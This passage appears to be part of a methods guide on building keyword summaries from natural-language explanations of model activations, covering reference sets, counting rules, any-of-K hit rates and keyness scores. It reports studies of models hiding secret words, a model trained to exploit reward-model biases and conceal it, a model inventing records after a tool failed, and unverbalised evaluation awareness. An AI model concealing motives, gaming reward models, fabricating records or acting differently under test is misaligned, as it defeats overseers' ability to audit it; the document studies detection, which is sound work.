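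A milder version of this can happen in any transcript. Tokens after an injected instruction can still carry information about it, so explanations of those tokens may mention the attack too. Using them as the reference would make the attack's vocabulary look less distinctive than it is. Positions before the instruction, or the same message without it, would be safer references. For claims about tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used real user traffic as a baseline.

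The baseline can also be another part of the same pool of explanations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any token. A language model then explains each feature from examples of text that activate it. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ranked features by dominance, their average share of the total activation, and used explanations of the middle half as the baseline for the words in other explanations. The explanations they quote all say that a feature "detects patterns". Because the baseline comes from the same pool, it cancels such phrases without a stop list.

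They split the most dominant quarter of features by how well each explanation predicted when its feature would be active. Explanations of the poorly explained features mentioned "XML tags" 34.2% more than the baseline and "attributes" 24.2% more, while those of the well explained features mentioned "conjunctions" 16.6% more. But the poorly explained group differs from the baseline in both dominance and average prediction score (about 0.43 versus 0.68), so "XML tags" may be typical of features that are hard to explain rather than of dominant features in particular. Poorly explained features from the middle quarters would have been a better baseline for this group.

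When an activation is built by combining others, the best reference is sometimes one of those components. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used word analogies to test whether an NLA can describe sums of activations. Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq, so the activation for "Greece", minus the one for "Athens", plus the one for "Baghdad", should be close to the one for "Iraq". When the activations came from the words themselves, the explanations named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time. But "Baghdad" alone might make the NLA mention Iraq without any arithmetic, so the useful comparison is with explanations of the activation for "Baghdad" alone.

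They therefore had the NLA explain the third word by itself and kept only the analogies whose answer appeared in none of those explanations. The success rate on the remaining analogies was 77% to 82%, so the association explained little of the original result. The association mattered more at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where the rate for Gemma 3 12B fell from 73.5% to 39.8%. This control is strict because it excludes an analogy if the third word produced the answer even once, even if the sum produced it far more often.

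### Other words of the same kind

An analyst can also compare a word with similar words in the same explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in their study of language switching in Opus 4.6. The study covered five transcripts, one each for switches to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Mentions of foreign languages other than the one the model eventually answered in stayed near zero.

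If the verbalizer tended to bring up foreign languages in general, it would have mentioned several of them, and if it tended to bring up Russian in particular, it would have done so in the other four transcripts as well. Neither comparison rules out that the explanations mentioned Russian because of a clue in the text, and the prompt in the Russian case mentioned vodka. However, the explanations had begun to mention Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

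This control works best when only one of the words can be right. If a model was uncertain between Russian and Ukrainian, explanations that mentioned both would be accurate, but the mentions of Ukrainian would look like background.

The Taboo models allow the same comparison on a larger scale, because each original model has 20 versions, each hiding a different word. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues made this comparison, "book" was the main exception: it turned up in 40% of cases for versions of Qwen2.5-7B that were hiding another word. A case counted as a hit if any of its four explanations contained the word, so a rate of only about 12% per explanation would produce that 40% if the four were independent. Both sides of the comparison have to be counted the same way, because an analyst who compared this 40% with a rate per single explanation in the target set would badly misjudge the word.

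The comparison mattered more once the team rewarded an NLA for naming secret words, because it might simply have learned to mention more concrete nouns. On models it had not seen in training, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B went from naming the right word in 9.2% of explanations to 35.8%. The rates for other models' secret words mostly stayed below 2%, so for most words, more guessing overall can't explain the improvement.

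But comparing Taboo models with each other would remove words that describe all of them. All 20 play the same game, so "hint" and "secret" would drop out as background, leaving only words like "moon" or "ship". To discover that these models are hiding something, an analyst has to compare them with a model that isn't hiding anything.

### The same text in the unmodified model

The obvious baseline is the original model, before the extra training. At any given position in a text, both models have received the same words, so the subject, the type of text and the position can't account for a difference between them. There are two ways to make the comparison, and they remove different things.

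One option is to have the verbalizer explain both activations and compare the word counts. Format words appear on both sides and cancel out. The disadvantage is that explanations are short, and most of each one may be about the text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that positions that revealed the secret word tended not to reveal that the model was hiding something, and they suggest that one strong concept can crowd another out of an explanation. The subject of the text could crowd out a faint effect of training in the same way.

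The other way is to subtract one activation from the other, as that team did, and have the verbalizer explain the difference. This removes the text but leaves the format labels described earlier. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also point out that the difference lacks the component that all of a model's activations share, so it is probably unlike anything the NLA was trained on.

Subtraction can also make a very small change look important. The team measured how far the extra training had moved each activation, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is about the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model. For the Taboo versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the median was 0.088 on neutral prompts and 0.300 on prompts about the secret word. The verbalizer receives every vector rescaled to the same length, so its input doesn't show whether a difference was large or small. An explanation for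 a position that training left almost unchanged would look just as confident and could be entirely noise, so it is worth checking the size of the change before counting any words.

After either comparison, the list can still include words that reflect side effects of the extra training. For example, fine-tuning on short, playful hints may make a model's activations more playful in general. Comparing against other models with the same kind of training helps identify these side effects, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing explanations of a difference with those for other fine-tuned models before interpreting them. For the Taboo models, comparing with the original model shows which words come from the training, and comparing with the other Taboo models then shows which of those words belong to one particular secret.

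The unmodified model is the wrong reference when it already has the property in question. If a model could recognise tests before its last round of training, "evaluation" may be equally common in both sets of explanations and so drop off the list, even though it accurately describes the newer model. The method also fails if the two models differ too much. Qwen2.5-Coder was made by extensively training Qwen2.5-7B further on code, and the original model's NLA could no longer reconstruct Qwen2.5-Coder's activations well enough to be usable.

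### A model that sees only the text

Many users of verbalizers want to learn something about a model that they couldn't learn by reading its input. The direct test is to have another model write explanations from the input text alone. If a word is just as frequent in those explanations as in the verbalizer's, its frequency doesn't show that the activation contributed anything.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this control on the kind of questions that earlier studies had used to show that verbalizers work. For example, the model under study reads a text that mentions a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. They tested Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations, called LIT. The control was an ordinary copy of the same model that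 saw the text and the question but no activations. These are the average scores over six kinds of question:

| Share of correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| The text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Access to activations gave no advantage on average, so these questions couldn't show whether the verbalizers had used anything beyond the text.

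Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations of a single layer, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. Its answers were right 64% of the time on average, the same as LIT's. The activations evidently held enough of the text that a verbalizer could recover it and answer from general knowledge, without finding anything else in them.

This possibility is known as text inversion. Torrielli and colleagues describe it as the usual objection to methods of this kind and credit it to Jakkli and colleagues. If a verbalizer has learned to predict the words around an activation, it can answer many questions by inferring the text and commenting on it, much as a person would. A keyword list made from its explanations could then be entirely accurate but contain only information already in the text.

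They answer the objection with the Taboo models. For each of four original models, they took three versions, one hiding "moon", one "ship" and one "snow", and gave them prompts that asked for the secret but contained none of these words. The three versions saw the same user message and surrounding chat tokens. At those positions, the explanations named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. Since the text was identical, a verbalizer that only recovered the text could not have told the three versions apart.

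This is strong evidence that an NLA can find something that is not in the text, but not that most of the words in its explanations describe such things. Although fine-tuning had built these models around a single word, that word appeared in the explanations at no more than a quarter of the positions.

#### What the verbalizer already knows

A verbalizer can also add knowledge of its own. Li and colleagues invented a set of people, gave them home countries, favourite foods and other details, and trained a model on their biographies. In the first version, the details fitted stereotypes associated with the names. LIT read this model's activations and named the right country 72% of the time. The researchers then shuffled the details so that the names no longer hinted at them, and trained another model. LIT's score fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original details more often than the shuffled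 ones the model had learned. With entirely made-up names and details, it scored zero.

They also tried the reverse, training a verbalizer on details of 200 made-up people and having it read the activations of a model that had not been trained on those details. A faithful verbalizer should have failed completely, but LIT was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the detail. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain some of this, but probably not the highest scores.

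Repeated sampling does not reduce this problem. If the verbalizer associates a name in the text with Brazil, "Brazil" may appear in most of its explanations and in none of the reference set. Asking the verbalizer's base model about the same text, without the activation, would show whether the association was already there. These experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and verbalizers that answer questions, so the effect may differ in size for a large NLA, but there is no reason to assume it disappears.

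#### Setting up the comparison for an NLA

For an NLA, the text-only model should receive only the text up to the chosen token, because the activation can't depend on anything later. It should also write in the NLA's format. The instruction that Claude followed to write the warm-start summaries is a convenient starting point, since it produces this kind of explanation from text alone. Some differences will remain because joint training has since changed the NLA's wording. An analyst can estimate these by running both explainers on ordinary texts and checking which words the NLA still uses more often.

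This is the strictest comparison so far, and it can remove a correct finding. Someone who reads the first line of the carrot couplet may well guess that the next will end in "rabbit". If a text-only model makes the same guess, the word drops off the list. But Opus 4.6 does seem to have been planning that rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and turned both versions back into activations. When they steered the model along the difference between the two, "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, though the steering worked only about half the time. The explanation had described something the model used, even though a reader could have guessed it.

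A word that fails the text-only comparison may still describe the activation correctly. The comparison shows only that the word's frequency isn't evidence that it does.

### A network that has learned nothing

Another control keeps the text but removes everything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model explained 100 features from each SAE. They scored each explanation by having the language model use it to identify which tokens in a set of examples had activated the feature.

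At the largest model size, 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. The researchers also ran a version in which every token received fresh random numbers each time it occurred, and its scores were close to chance. So the scoring method works, and the random networks must contain something that can be explained.

A random network's activations mostly reflect the input text. The network still turns the same word into similar numbers every time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "the" or on commas, and an explanation that says so is correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens and found that features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those of the trained model became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The gap in explanation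 scores was also wider for small models, so the result doesn't hold equally across model sizes.

For a keyword summary of features, explanations from a randomised copy of the model make a useful reference set. They share the texts, the SAE method and the explaining model with the target, and differ only in what the network has learned. They could show whether a random network also produces features for kinds of token, such as "conjunctions" and "XML tags". The comparison by Zhang and Wang can't show this, because it compares one part of a trained model's features with another part.

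Comparing against a randomised network removes real signal when the trained model uses simple features that the random network also has. A feature for commas may help the trained model handle lists, but it will look like background because the random network has one too. The method also doesn't carry over directly to NLAs. An NLA is trained on the activations of one trained model, and those of a randomised copy would be as far outside its training data as a random vector.

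## Turning explanations into counts

After choosing a reference set, the analyst has to decide what to count and apply the same rules to both sets. Some of these rules can change the order of the list, though most look like clerical details.

### Occurrences, explanations or objects

The three ways of counting rank the words of the invented example differently. This table divides each word's rate in the target set by its rate in the reference set:

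| Target rate divided by reference rate | "structure" | "secret" | "Joseon" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Occurrences per 1,000 words | 1.0 | 5 | 50 |
| Share of explanations | 1.0 | 4.8 | 45 |
| Share of activations | 1.0 | 10 | 5 |

"Joseon" is far ahead on the first two counts but falls behind "secret" on the last, because only one target activation produced it. The bottom row is the most useful for a claim about all 20 activations.

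Counting every occurrence of a word is the riskiest method, because a verbalizer that mentions something once tends to repeat it. The explanation of the carrot couplet that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print contains "rabbit" a dozen times, but these all repeat one guess, so the count overstates the evidence. The warning sign is a word whose occurrences far outnumber the explanations containing it. "Joseon" occurs an average of 4.4 times per target explanation that contains it, and "secret" only 1.25 times.

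The share of activations has a different weakness, in that common words reach 100% and stay there. "Structure" appears at least once for every activation in both sets. If its share of target explanations rose from 60% to 95%, the bottom row would not change.

The count also depends on what is treated as a separate object. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared models on 20 prompts, but at positions before the user's message the activation difference is the same vector for all 20. Four explanations per prompt therefore gave 80 explanations of one vector, so the secret word turned up there for nearly all the prompts or nearly none. An analyst who treated the prompts as separate objects could report a word as found in 20 out of 20 cases when there was only one case.

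A comparison from image classification also suggests caution about words repeated within a single run. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) looked for words that describe what makes a classifier put an image in a given class. Their program fills the blank in "a picture of a ...", generates an image from the sentence, and adjusts the word to raise the classifier's score. They ran it four times per class, kept the final word from each run, and barred that word from later runs. They compared this with taking the 5 or 10 most frequent words from a single run.

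They then used the words to sort images into subgroups and measured the result with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly included images and has a maximum of 1. For one class, the frequent words scored 0.66 (top 5) and 0.67 (top 10), and the words from separate runs scored 0.76. For the other class, the scores were almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.99. The two methods also differ in how many words they use and whether they allow repeats, so frequency ranking may not fully explain the gap. But a single run can get stuck on one idea, as a single explanation can.

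### Which strings count as the same word

The four words DEXTER found for waterbirds were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". "Sea" and "seas" took two of the four places despite the ban on repeats, because the program treated them as different words. Near-duplicates like these are easy to spot in a keyword summary, but it is harder to notice when "secrets", "secrecy" and "secretive" each fall just below the cut-off, even though their combined count would rank near the top.

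Merging forms too freely causes the opposite error. Blasi Núñez and colleagues matched each secret word only as a whole word, so "dance" did not match "dancer". For general talk of concealment they used a list of search patterns that Claude Opus 5.5 had written, and some of these match more or less than a reader would expect:

- "secret" also matches "secretary".
- "reveal" also matches "humorous reveal", a phrase from the explanation of the carrot couplet, where the model was planning a rhyme and hiding nothing.
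- "hint" and "clue" match only at the end of a word, so "hints" and "clues" don't count.
- "I cannot say" is the paper's own example of this vocabulary, but the closest pattern matches "can't say" and not "cannot say".

The researchers warn that results for this list depend on its exact contents. They add that word matching misses paraphrases and can count incidental mentions, which they controlled for only with the secret words.

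Punctuation and spelling matter more than usual because NLA explanations are clipped. One of the explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted as a sign of test awareness contains "evaluation/benchmark". A program that splits text only at spaces would record this as one word and miss both words inside it. Another explanation contains "swebench", which is normally written "SWE-bench". In the warm-start summary of the Korean text, Claude wrote "Jos[eon Dynasty]", which a program that splits at brackets would turn into "jos" and "eon". Such errors leave odd entries far down the list, so the rare entries are worth checking too.

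Synonyms are harder to handle. The idea of poetry recurs throughout the explanation of the couplet, but its count is split among "limerick", "poem", "verse" and "rhyme". Grouping synonyms takes judgement, and an analyst who groups them after seeing the target set can push almost any theme up the list. It is safer to define the groups beforehand or build them from the reference set alone.

Bazzani and Mossing avoided the problem in their own test with Taboo models. A language model read each explanation and made three guesses at the secret word, and the explanation passed if one of them was right. An explanation about white flakes and winter could pass without containing "snow". The test measures whether a reader could work out the word, which is a looser standard than whether the NLA named it. It also requires knowing in advance that there is a secret word.

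Phrases need to be counted as well as single words. In the investigation of a model with a hidden motive, described below, successful explanations referred to "known reward model biases". The separate words "reward", "model" and "biases" lose most of this meaning, and "model" is likely to be common in the reference set anyway. Counting pairs and triples of neighbouring words keeps such phrases together, but the list then contains "final", "token" and "final token" as three entries for the same phrase. A phrase search also has to allow for word endings, because a whole-word search for "reward model bias" would miss "reward model biases".

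### Negated and copied words

"No sign of deception" and "clear sign of deception" each add one to the count for "deception". Two sets of explanations that claim opposite things can therefore produce the same keyword list. The analyst has to read some of the matches in context, or count a word separately when "no", "not" or "without" comes shortly before it. Deleting "not" as a stop word would prevent this separate count and break the concealment list, which includes "not allowed to" and "not supposed to".

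Negation may be less of a problem for explanations of activation differences. In the analogy test, Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the activation for one word from the sum of the activations for two others, and the explanations almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The NLA apparently omitted the concept rather than describing it as absent.

Words copied from the input are much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the text. Explanations also often repeat input words without quoting a passage. In the analogy test, explanations at the third word's position named that word ("Baghdad", in the example about Iraq) 45% to 78% of the time, depending on the model.

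If most keywords are copied from the transcript, the summary reads like a keyword list of the transcript. In the explanation of the couplet, "carrot" occurs about half as often as "rabbit", and both would rank high. But only "carrot" is in the prompt, so only "rabbit" could give an analyst information that reading the prompt would not. The simplest remedy is to mark every keyword that already occurs in the text before the chosen token. Deleting these keywords would remove correct descriptions of the subject.

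The verbalizer can also copy words from its own prompt. The prompt is a request for the "semantic content" of an "activation vector", so the analyst should mark those words too.

### Unequal and truncated explanations

Every explanation in the invented example is 100 words long, but real ones vary, and a longer explanation is more likely to contain any given word. If a word has a 5% chance of appearing in any 100 words, it will appear in almost 10% of 200-word explanations. Dividing occurrences by the total number of words corrects for this, but the share of explanations and the share of activations stay inflated. When one set has longer explanations, many unrelated words, including dull ones like "although", will appear somewhat more common in that set by these two measures.

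When an explanation reaches the NLA's token limit, truncation removes its last part, which describes the very end of the text in the format learned from the warm start. If more explanations reach the limit in the target set than in the reference set, "final token" will seem unusually rare in the target, and descriptions of the last few words will be missing. A quick check is to count the explanations that lack the closing tag specified in the verbalizer's prompt.

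Cutting all explanations to the same number of words makes the shares comparable, but it deliberately creates the same gap at the end. Comparing only explanations of similar length avoids this gap but discards some explanations.

### Lists fixed in advance and lists found in the data

A word list written before anyone reads the explanations can be tested on them directly. If the analyst picks the words from the explanations instead, some will stand out by chance, so the analyst should measure their rates again on explanations that weren't used to pick them.

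Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a list of related terms to follow an NLA's progress during training. The NLA described a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. This model's training included documents about an invented academic paper on the biases of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. The researchers applied the NLA to nine prompts at the token that marks the assistant's turn and searched the explanations for terms connected with the hidden motive.

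Mentions generally increased as the NLA's training went on, but they also spiked about halfway through, which the researchers could not explain. They suggest that the spike may be noise in the string matching, or that an NLA's ability to report any one concept may not improve steadily. Both are plausible. With only nine prompts, one more prompt producing the terms can raise the share that do by 11 percentage points. Bazzani and Mossing trained a different set of NLAs and found that some abilities peaked early. For example, explanations became less likely to mention a plausible technique behind a mathematical answer, even while reconstruction kept improving.

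Splitting the count by term and by prompt would show whether one word or one prompt caused the spike. Counting unrelated terms at the same points in training would also help, since a spike in those counts too would suggest that the explanations had changed in some general way, such as getting longer.

The same investigation shows that a fixed list can miss relevant words. NLAs trained on a later layer of the model did not produce the reward-model terms, but they often mentioned the specific biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. An analyst using only the fixed list would have concluded that their explanations contained nothing relevant, while a count of all words might well have revealed "chocolate".

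### Per-sample and any-of-K hit rates

Once the list and the matching rule are settled, each explanation either contains a match or doesn't. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if explanation $j$ of object $i$ contains at least one word from the list, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ objects with $K$ explanations each, Blasi Núñez and colleagues define two hit rates:

$$\mathrm{HR}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}x_{ij}$$

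$$\mathrm{HR}_{\mathrm{any}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le K}x_{ij}$$

The per-sample rate, HR, is the share of explanations with a match. The any-of-K rate is the share of objects with a match in at least one of their $K$ explanations. In the invented target set, "secret" matches 48 of 200 explanations, a per-sample rate of 24%, and at least one explanation for 16 of 20 objects, an any-of-10 rate of 80%.

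The any-of-K rate rises with $K$ even if the word has nothing to do with the object. If each explanation independently contains the word with probability $p$, the chance of at least one match is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

The next table compares a word that appears in 2% of reference explanations and 10% of target explanations:

| | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference set | 2% | 8% | 18% | 64% |
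| Target set | 10% | 34% | 65% | 99% |
| Ratio | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

With 50 explanations per object, a word with a 2% background rate appears at least once in the explanations for about 64% of objects that have no connection to it. Finding the word in 64% of transcripts would therefore reflect only background. The target and reference sets also need the same number of explanations per object, $K$. Checking 50 explanations per object in the target but only 4 in the reference would make this word look eight times as common in the target, even if its true rate were 2% in both.

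The formula gives an upper limit when the word is much more common in explanations of some objects than of others. In the invented reference set, "secret" appears in 5% of explanations. If those were spread evenly, 40% of activations would have at least one explanation containing the word. Only 8% do, because explanations of the same activation tend to repeat each other. Since $p$ alone does not determine the any-of-K background rate, the analyst has to measure it on real reference objects.

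Despite the inflation, an any-of-K rule is useful for signals that appear in only a few places. If one position in 50 reveals a secret, the per-sample rate over all 50 is at most 2%, and an analyst could easily overlook the signal. Bazzani and Mossing found large differences in how widely signals spread. In their Taboo models, explanations mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than elsewhere. Averaging the activations over wider stretches of text before explaining them made the word steadily harder to recover.

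Another test used a model that invented records after a tool failed. Explanations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to refer to the invention, and averaging over a stretch of text helped until the stretch became longer than the passage. When a signal is spread this evenly, using the per-sample rate within the passage loses little and avoids the inflation.

### Counting signs of evaluation awareness

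Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an any-of-50 rule to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA explain each one. A language model then graded whether each explanation referred to a test or benchmark, or only described the format or subject of the task. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 explanations received a positive grade. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

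To find the background rate, they applied the same rule to 50 internal transcripts of ordinary use of the coding tool Claude Code. It marked 2 of them (4%), which they took as an approximate noise floor. If the 50 explanations of each transcript were independent, that would correspond to about one positive explanation in 1,200. So the grader must produce very few false positives on ordinary text, because a rate of even 2% per explanation would have marked most of the transcripts.

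Both marked transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The explanations apparently identified that subject correctly, but the conversations were not about the model's own situation. The background rate therefore depends on what users talk about, and it would be higher for a team whose work is building tests. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% on real traffic from claude.ai.

The researchers then applied the rule to 16 evaluations, seven that test alignment and nine that test capabilities. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output. Anthropic gives figures for two evaluations. The rate was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

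The blackmail test was the only one where the model wrote about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and the NLA measure there was lower than the written one. The gap can't be due only to those passages being short, because even the explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure isn't calibrated, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They also call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary. Drawing 100 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would raise every figure, even if the model stayed the same. If explanations were independent, 26% would become 45% and the noise floor would rise from 4% to 8%.

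They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, and one of their experiments supports that use. On all six evaluations they tried, the rate rose when they added a vector to the model's activations that pushed it towards recognising a test, and fell when the vector pushed it away.

Comparisons over time need the same counting rule throughout. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a later figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, a judge scored it from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reported the share that scored 6 or higher. A 6 requires evidence that the awareness influenced a concrete choice, so a transcript in which the model recognised the test and carried on as usual doesn't count. The increase from 26% to 43% therefore can't be read as a trend. Cheema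 also argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the awareness was even in this one model.

Calibrating the any-of-50 rule would require a model whose awareness of being tested is known independently of its explanations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a candidate, a model designed to write the section sign (§) whenever it recognises a test but never to mention the test in words. If the sign tracks awareness reliably, comparing it with the rule's results on the model's transcripts would show how many cases the rule misses and how many it wrongly adds.

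## Measuring how distinctive a word is

After counting, the analyst needs a keyness score, a single number to sort the words by. Corpus linguists have proposed dozens of these scores. Most use the same four counts, but they can produce very different lists. In the invented example, the best-known scores put "Joseon" first, although it came from only one of the 20 target activations.

### The two-by-two table

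These are the four counts for any one word:

| | Target set | Reference set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Occurrences of the word | $a$ | $b$ |
| All other words | $n_T-a$ | $n_R-b$ |

Here $n_T$ and $n_R$ are the total numbers of words in the two sets. If the word were equally common in both, its $a+b$ occurrences would divide in proportion to those totals, which gives the expected counts:

$$E_T=\frac{n_T\,(a+b)}{n_T+n_R},\qquad E_R=\frac{n_R\,(a+b)}{n_T+n_R}$$

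The invented reference set is five times as large as the target set, so a word equally common in both should have about one-sixth of its occurrences in the target. "Secret" occurs 120 times in total, so its expected counts are 20 in the target and 100 in the reference, but it actually occurs 60 times in each. Keyness scores measure this gap in different ways.

### The log-likelihood statistic

Analysts usually measure how distinctive a word is with the log-likelihood statistic, $G^2$. About 80% of the 47 keyness studies surveyed in *Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023) used it. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, recommended it for text because older tests approximate word counts with a bell curve, which fails for rare words. If a word has an expected count of 0.01 in a passage of 100 words, the bell curve underestimates the chance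 of seeing it at all by a factor of about $4\times10^{20}$. Analysts can't leave rare words out, because they make up most of any vocabulary.

The statistic compares two hypotheses. One gives the word a single rate in both sets, and the other gives it a separate rate in each. For each hypothesis, the analyst finds the rates that make the observed counts most probable. With $L(p;k,n)=p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ and the pooled rate $\hat p=(a+b)/(n_T+n_R)$,

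$$G^2=2\ln\frac{L(a/n_T;\,a,n_T)\;L(b/n_R;\,b,n_R)}{L(\hat p;\,a,n_T)\;L(\hat p;\,b,n_R)}$$

This simplifies to $2\sum O\ln(O/E)$, where the sum runs over the four cells of the table, $O$ is the observed count and $E$ the expected one. The cells for "all other words" hardly matter when a word is rare, and UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, a widely used online tool, leaves them out:

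$$G^2=2\left(a\ln\frac{a}{E_T}+b\ln\frac{b}{E_R}\right)$$

For "secret" this is $2(60\ln 3+60\ln 0.6)$, or 70.5. "Structure" scores 0.08 and "Joseon" scores 118. Including the other two cells changes each score by at most 0.1. The score is never negative, so the analyst also has to check which set uses the word more.

$G^2$ measures how much evidence there is for a difference, so it grows with the amount of text and doubles if every count doubles. "Structure" is only 2% more frequent in the target set than in the reference set, but with about fifty times as much text, this difference would pass the usual significance test. Very common words can get high scores this way, and in a set of explanations those are often format words.

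$G^2$ can overstate how distinctive a rare word is when the word is repeated, because it counts each occurrence as separate evidence. Dunning knew that neighbouring words in a text are not independent, but argued that the dependence fades quickly with distance. In explanations it may not fade at all, so the 40 occurrences of "Joseon" are closer to one piece of evidence than to 40.

### Ratios of frequencies

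A simpler approach is to ask how many times as frequent the word is in the target set. Andrew Hardie, a corpus linguist, proposed the binary logarithm of this ratio in a post for the research centre CASS, *Log Ratio*:

$$\text{log ratio}=\log_2\frac{a/n_T}{b/n_R}$$

A score of 0 means the word is equally frequent in both sets, and each additional point doubles the ratio. "Structure" scores 0.03, "secret" 2.3 and "Joseon" 5.6. More text makes the estimate more precise but doesn't systematically raise it.

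Two other popular scores contain nearly the same information:

$$\%\text{DIFF}=100\left(\frac{a/n_T}{b/n_R}-1\right),\qquad \text{odds ratio}=\frac{a/(n_T-a)}{b/(n_R-b)}$$

%DIFF is 2% for "structure", 400% for "secret" and 4,900% for "Joseon". The odds ratios are 1.02, 5.01 and 50.1, almost the same as the plain ratios of 1.02, 5 and 50. As Sönning notes, all these scores put words in the same order, so the choice affects only how easy the numbers are to read.

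That changes when the unit is an explanation instead of a word. If 59% of reference explanations contain "structure", its share in the target can be at most 1.7 times as high. An increase to 95% would give a log ratio of only 0.7, so the word would rank low despite the large change. The odds ratio has no such ceiling and would be about 13. It is therefore better for detecting changes in format words, though readers easily mistake an odds ratio of 13 for "13 times as common".

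Ratios work badly for rare words and are undefined for words that never occur in the reference set. The usual remedy is to add a small number. The R function described in R Documentation's *keyness* adds one half to each count and each total. A word that occurs once in the invented target set and never in the reference set then gets a log ratio of 3.9, well above the 2.3 for "secret". Gabrielatos and Marchi (2011), who proposed %DIFF in *Keyness*, instead replaced a reference frequency of zero with $10^{-19}$, which puts every such word at the top of the list. Explanations contain many words that occur only once, such as those for the white jacket in the explanation of the carrot couplet, so a list sorted by ratio alone may begin with the verbalizer's stray details.

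*Measuring Keyness* (Evert, 2022) also discusses SimpleMaths, a score used by the commercial tool Sketch Engine. It adds a constant to both frequencies per million words before dividing. With the default constant of 1, "Joseon" scores 48.8 and "secret" scores 5.0, but with a constant of 10,000, "secret" scores 1.23 and "Joseon" scores 1.20. Analysts can set the constant to favour rare or common words, but Evert finds no statistical justification for the formula, and someone who adjusts the constant after seeing the list can choose which word ranks higher.

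### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) comes from information theory. It measures how much more often a word occurs together with the target set than it would if the two were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w;T)=\log_2\frac{p(w\mid T)}{p(w)}=\log_2\frac{a}{E_T}$$

The scores are 0.03 for "structure", 1.58 for "secret" and 2.45 for "Joseon". PMI resembles the log ratio but compares the target with both sets combined, which limits how high it can go. In the invented example the maximum is $\log_2 6$, or 2.58. Every word absent from the reference set reaches this maximum, whether it occurs once or 500 times, and so outranks "Joseon". Dunning warned that estimates of mutual information are too high when counts are small.

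The maximum PMI also depends on the relative sizes of the two sets. Doubling the reference set would raise it to 3.46, so PMI scores from two analyses are comparable only if the ratio of set sizes is the same in both. The log ratio does not depend on the relative sizes of the sets.

### Weighted log-odds with a prior

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, wanted a measure that favours neither common words nor rare ones. They compared what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's word frequencies from the other's put "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican list. Log-odds ratios favoured rare words, such as the stems of "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". The odds of a Republican saying "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby".

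In both lists, words reach the extremes because their scores vary the most by chance. These are common words when the score is a difference between frequencies, and rare words when it is a log-odds ratio. Deleting stop words or setting a minimum frequency hides the worst examples without solving the problem. A stop list would also have removed "her", which is an important word in a debate about abortion.

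Their solution is to divide the log-odds ratio by its estimated standard error, after adding some imaginary text to both sets. Let $\alpha_0$ be the number of imaginary words added to each set and $\alpha_w$ the number of them that are the word $w$. Then

$$\hat\delta_w=\ln\frac{a+\alpha_w}{n_T+\alpha_0-a-\alpha_w}-\ln\frac{b+\alpha_w}{n_R+\alpha_0-b-\alpha_w}$$

$$z_w=\hat\delta_w\Big/\sqrt{\frac{1}{a+\alpha_w}+\frac{1}{b+\alpha_w}}$$

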